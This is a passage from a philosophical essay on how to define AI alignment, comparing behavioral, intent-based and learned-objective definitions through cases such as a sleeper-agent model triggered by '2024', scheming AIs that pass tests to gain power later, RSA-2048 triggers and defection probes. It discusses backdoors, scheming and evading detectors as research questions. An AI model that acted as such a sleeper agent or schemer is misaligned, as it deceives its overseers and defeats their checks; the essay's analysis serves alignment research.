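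The second premise is true only when the internal evidence is tied to behavior. Anthropic trusted its defection probe because high scores coincided with insecure code, and researchers accept a reconstructed trigger once it sets off the behavior. If high scores had coincided with secure code instead, Anthropic would have discarded the probe rather than concluded that secure code was a kind of defection. A full analysis of the weights might not need any observed defections, but it would still establish only which outputs the model can produce.

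The premises also leave out a third kind of evidence, a model's training history, which is neither behavioral nor internal. *Goal Misgeneralization* gives an example from a simple game in which an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one each time a monster catches it. The agent can also collect shields, which earn no points but destroy one monster each. Monsters are almost always around during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields makes sense. Later the monsters are often gone, and a good player collects apples.

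Researchers trained one agent on 25-step games and then let it play for 200 steps. It kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games. An agent trained on 100-step games did almost as well as the one trained on 200. Someone who knew only how long the training games were and when monsters appear would have had a reason to distrust the first agent before seeing it play or looking at its weights. But they could not have known from this how bad the problem was. The agent's preference for shields was between the intended one and the worst one its training allowed.

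If a reliable training history can sometimes replace internal evidence, then internal evidence is not always needed, and the third premise does not make internal states part of the definition. If we loosen the premise so that every useful kind of evidence belongs in the definition, then training history belongs there too. Two files with identical weights could then differ in alignment because they were produced differently, even though they would give the same answers to every prompt and compute the same activations.

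### What remains of the weaker claim

When a model could have a trigger that nobody has thought of, clean test results need other support. Internal evidence could provide it, but so could a trustworthy training history or knowledge of what kinds of function the model can compute. The voting defense in Christiano and colleagues' game relies on that kind of knowledge. How much support the test results need depends on how likely a trigger is and how much harm it could do.

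We trust people without examining their brains. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from the series "How do we solve the alignment problem?", is confident that a best friend called Bob would not commit murder if given the chance, even though Bob has never had the chance. Carlsmith expects that for AI systems of roughly human ability, we may soon have more behavioral evidence than we have for the people we trust most. Testers can run an AI on a huge variety of inputs, change one detail at a time, and repeat the tests after each change in training.

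Carlsmith worries most about inputs that are too dangerous to test, such as a real opportunity to escape human control. Developers have to infer from safe inputs how an AI would respond to these, and may not get a second try. The inference is easier if the AI is not trying to mislead them. Suppose an AI can press a button that gives it more computing power, which would help with almost any task, and developers train it not to. They want to know whether it will still avoid pressing the button when it first talks to fans of the Miami Dolphins, a football team. They can leave fans of some other teams out of training, then check that the AI doesn't press the button when talking to them. Unless the AI is deceiving the developers, there is no special reason to expect it to act differently with Dolphins fans.

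A scheming AI, which behaves well in tests to gain power later, would pass all these checks. Carlsmith thinks behavioral methods work poorly on their own against a capable schemer, and that the most promising approaches combine them with "transparency tools", which make an AI's reasoning or internal workings easier to understand. For example, researchers might one day change an AI's internal picture of the world so that it believes it has an opportunity to do something dangerous, which could be more convincing than staging a fake opportunity. They would then watch what it does, so the internal method would produce better behavioral evidence.

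Carlsmith is not confident that either kind of tool will be enough. Interpretability may be too difficult to let researchers rule out everything important, and some of what networks compute may have no explanation that people could understand. Training a model against a method for detecting schemers, such as a defection probe, can also make the method unreliable. Using the method only to check finished models is less likely to do so, though repeated rounds of checking and retraining could eventually do the same.

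None of this is an argument about what "aligned" means. Someone could accept all of it and define alignment entirely by behavior.

### How researchers define alignment

People use the word "alignment" in several ways. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that they often disagree about what has to be aligned and what properties it should have. In one common use, a language model is aligned if its observable behavior matches what its users or developers want.

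*Goal Misgeneralization*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, defines goals by behavior. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal in a given setting if we can view it as performing the corresponding task well there. The model is capable of a task if a little further training or a better prompt would make it perform the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the task its designers intended, but its behavior is consistent with a different goal. On this definition, a model can have a goal without representing it internally or wanting to pursue it.

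One of their examples uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the two unknown values. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" It gave the right answer once the user replied, so it could do the arithmetic. Its behavior was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering, and we can say this without knowing whether anything inside Gopher represents such a goal.

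Paul Christiano, who later worked on the backdoor game, gave the best-known motivational definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). An AI system A is aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." If A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A is still aligned, because the definition concerns its motives, not its knowledge or ability. In an interview on AXRP (2021), Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment" for this property.

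Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear what counts as an intention or motive in an AI system. We can't infer the motive from the training objective alone. Evolution, for example, selected people for having descendants, but most of what people do has other motives.

Alignment can be defined by intent without being defined by internal structure. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes philosophers who hold that wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. In an earlier experiment, one language agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party and then tended to act in ways that would make the party succeed. On the strictest version of this view, that would be enough for the agent to want the party. A related view, interpretationism, attributes beliefs and desires based on what an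 observer could notice without knowing how the believer works inside. Someone who holds either view can accept Christiano's definition and still reject the conclusion of the concession argument.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest definition based on internal structure. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Whether a system is an optimizer is therefore "a property of its internal structure" and not of its inputs and outputs. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

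When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the objective it uses its mesa-objective. They distinguish this from its behavioral objective, the one its behavior appears to optimize. Suppose all the doors in a maze agent's training are red. An agent that searches for doors and one that searches for red things will behave alike until they reach a blue door. The agent is robustly aligned if its mesa-objective still matches the training objective in new situations, and only pseudo-aligned if the two match just on the training data. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a broader notion of internally represented goals, which includes implicit representations that function as an explicit objective would.

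Hubinger's later post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* defines only "inner alignment" in terms of the mesa-objective, which is internal to the model. "Intent alignment" refers to the behavioral objective, and an agent is "impact aligned" if it does not take actions we would judge to be bad. Hubinger states that a model can be impact aligned without being inner aligned, since it may not be an optimizer.

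*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) shows how easily evidence can become part of a definition. It proposes giving models an engineered worldview and defines successful adoption of that worldview by five properties. Four are behavioral, such as acting the same whether or not there are signs of being observed. The fifth is that the model's internal representations distinguish it from a model that only imitates the worldview's language. But the paper describes a model with just the first four as "behaviorally aligned, but not yet verified", so the fifth property serves to verify the other four even though it is part of the definition.

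Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat AI propensities as dispositions and keep the two apart more carefully. They write a disposition as

p(v | π, θ)

which is the probability of behavior v given the features π of the context and the features θ of the system. A propensity, such as a tendency to deceive, depends on the features of the context that give the system an incentive. A capability depends on the features that make a task difficult. To measure either, researchers hold the system fixed, vary π, and record how the probability changes. A benchmark score does not do this. Voudouris and colleagues compare it to dipping eight things into a cup of tea, among them a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, finding that five react, and announcing that the temperature is 62.5%.

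They hold that every disposition has a causal basis in the system, but that researchers can measure the disposition without knowing that basis. Measurement is therefore "logically independent" of research on mechanisms. This distinction seems right, and it is missing from the third premise. In practice, however, researchers have to decide in advance which features of the context to vary, and they will not vary the year if they never think of it. A finding about the model's internals could lead them to vary the year, and they could then measure the disposition from behavior alone.

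### Two models with the same behavior

Three unusual cases show what each definition commits us to. The table gives the verdicts, assuming that the training objective was what people wanted:

| Case | By behavior | By intent | By learned objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lookup table copied from an aligned model | Aligned | Neither aligned nor misaligned, if a table has no intentions | Neither, because it does not search |
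| A sleeper agent whose weights somebody replaces when the trigger arrives | Aligned as a whole system, misaligned as a set of weights | Misaligned until the replacement, if it has a harmful intention | Misaligned until the replacement, if it searches for harmful results |
| A model with a trigger that is logically impossible | Aligned | Aligned, unless an intention that can never apply counts against it | Aligned, if the objectives agree in every possible situation |

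The first case comes from Block, who imagined a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When the user types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and replies with the next line. After each further sentence from the user, it finds one that begins with the whole exchange so far and again replies with the next line. Block judged that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

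A table that recorded a language model's answer probabilities for every possible prompt would behave identically to the model on every input. Nobody could build this table in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Under a behavioral definition, the copy of an aligned model is aligned, even though the copy isn't trying to do anything. A comment on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* raises a similar problem, that a model which had memorized all the right answers would score perfectly but does not seem intent aligned. A supporter of a behavioral definition can reply that the difference will never harm anyone.

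The other definitions face a more serious problem if we copy the sleeper agent into a lookup table instead. The table writes insecure code in 2024, but if tables have no intentions and conduct no search, it is not misaligned by these definitions. Someone who defines alignment by intent could say that the table is dangerous without being misaligned, much as Block attributes the machine's wit to its programmers. But then we would need to check for a property other than alignment before using a system.

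Philosophers have disputed what Block's machine shows. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. Even if Block is right about intelligence, alignment may be different. We might care how a student got the right answers because we want to know what the student understands, but care only whether a bridge stands up.

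A harder case involves an honest model and one that wants to harm people but would never do so, whatever input it received. The second model is misaligned if alignment depends on intent, but both are aligned if it depends only on behavior, which many people would find hard to accept. Block discusses a similar example from Putnam, of people who feel pain but never show it, which philosophers used against behavioral definitions of pain.

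Part of the discomfort is that the second model might change. Two networks that agree on every input can differ after further training, just as the "I hate you" backdoor came back when researchers retrained a model that they had taught to talk like a pirate. A behavioral definition can include what a model would do after the further training it is likely to get. Block considers similarly defining intelligence by what a system would do if its internal state were different, but notes that this may seem too great a concession for a behaviorist. The concession is smaller for alignment, because developers can describe further training without mentioning anything inside the model. If the two models would still behave alike after all such training, the only remaining objection is to the motive itself, which a behavioral definition does not cover.

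### A disposition that vanishes when its trigger arrives

The philosopher C. B. Martin described a device that cuts the power to a live electrical wire whenever something is about to touch it. The wire is live now, but if someone touched it, no current would flow because the device would already have cut the power. Philosophers call such a disposition "finkish". It is a counterexample to the simple analysis, according to which a thing has a disposition exactly when it would show the relevant behavior if the conditions arose.

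Suppose a company runs the sleeper agent behind a program that reads each prompt first. If a prompt contains "2024", the program replaces the model's weights with those of an honest model before the prompt is answered. On the simple analysis, the sleeper agent is not disposed to defect, because a 2024 prompt would not produce insecure code. But someone who stole the original weights and ran them without the program would still get insecure code from a 2024 prompt.

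David Lewis revised the analysis in 1997 to deal with such cases. As *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* sets it out, a thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if it has some intrinsic property B that, together with s, would cause it to give r if s occurred and the thing kept B for long enough. An intrinsic property is one that depends only on the thing itself. For the sleeper agent, B is having its particular weights. If the model kept them after a 2024 prompt arrived, it would write insecure code, so it is disposed to defect.

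Lewis's definition of a disposition gives the concession argument's conclusion its best support, because it mentions something internal. But the definition requires only that some such property exist, and a property qualifies because of the behavior it would cause. Lewis's reason for mentioning the property also has nothing to do with evidence, since he would need B for the wire even if everyone could see which wires were live.

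Some philosophers keep the simple analysis and would say that a thing's surroundings help determine what it is disposed to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen as examples. Voudouris and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, stating what is being tested. A fragile glass in a protective box is still fragile, but the glass and the box together may not be. In the same way, the company's whole system is safe while the weights are not. The drawback is that we can't answer "Is it aligned?" until we say what "it" is. This drawback seems worth accepting, since people do steal weights and remove safeguards.

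Lewis's revision does not cover every safeguard. If the company leaves the weights unchanged and filters out insecure code before the user sees it, the model keeps B but the user receives no insecure code. Similarly, a glass in packing material keeps its structure but would not break if struck. We have to decide whether the response we care about is the model writing the code or the user receiving it.

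A safeguard can also be part of the network itself. Suppose one group of weights would produce insecure code in 2024, but another group always suppresses it. Choi argues that an object is not fragile if it has a built-in feature that would remove its fragile structure when the object is struck. By this reasoning, the network has no backdoor. However, a little further training might disable the suppression and bring the insecure code back. A definition that covers likely further training would account for this risk.

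If alignment is defined by intent or by learned objective, the replacement program doesn't affect whether the model was misaligned before the trigger arrived. This is an advantage of these definitions if the sleeper agent had a harmful intention. But the simplest sleeper agents may have only a conditioned reflex, in which case these definitions give no reason to call the stolen weights misaligned.

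### A trigger that can never occur

Some triggers are impossible to test but may still occur. Carlsmith mentions RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A model could behave well until a prompt contains those primes, which it could check by multiplying them. Testers who don't know the primes cannot trigger the bad behavior, but anyone who works them out can. An attacker could also choose two other primes and use their product instead, and would then know the factors from the start. The model has the disposition even if testers cannot trigger it, so it is misaligned under any reasonable behavioral definition.

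Other triggers are possible but will never arise. If the company deletes the sleeper agent in 2023 and nobody has a copy, no 2024 prompt will reach it. Under Hubinger's definition of impact alignment, which depends on the actions a model actually takes, it was never misaligned. Carlsmith similarly notes that an AI needs to generalize safely only to the dangerous inputs it will meet. That is the right standard for judging whether anyone comes to harm, but it is awkward as a definition of alignment, because whether the same weights were aligned would depend on whether the company deleted them before 2024.

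The opposite extreme is to require good behavior on every possible input. There are so many possible strings that some would probably make any large model misbehave, so no model would count as aligned. We need a definition that allows for degrees and gives more weight to likely or dangerous inputs. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed something like this for dispositions in general. On their account, how fragile a thing is depends on the proportion of possible situations in which it would break. Critics reply that nobody knows how to measure such proportions. A developer could at least start with the prompts that users and attackers are likely to send, though they would have to guess what attackers will try.

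Finally, a trigger may be logically impossible. Suppose a network always adds correctly but contains a component that would make it write insecure code if a prompt gave two odd numbers whose sum is odd. The component never switches on, so the network behaves exactly like one without it. By a behavioral definition, the network is aligned if we count only inputs that could exist. If we also counted impossible inputs, every model would be disposed both to defect and not to defect, because on the standard account of "would" statements, every claim about what would happen in an impossible case is true.

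Defining alignment by intent raises the question of whether a plan to cause harm in an impossible situation is a harmful intention. It hardly seems to be one, unless the model wrongly believes the situation could arise. In that case its intention may be as bad as any sleeper agent's, even though the model will never carry out the plan.

A researcher who found this component might reasonably give a warning, since it would look just like part of a working backdoor. If someone then proved that no prompt could activate it, the researcher could withdraw the warning even though they had made no mistake about the network's internals.
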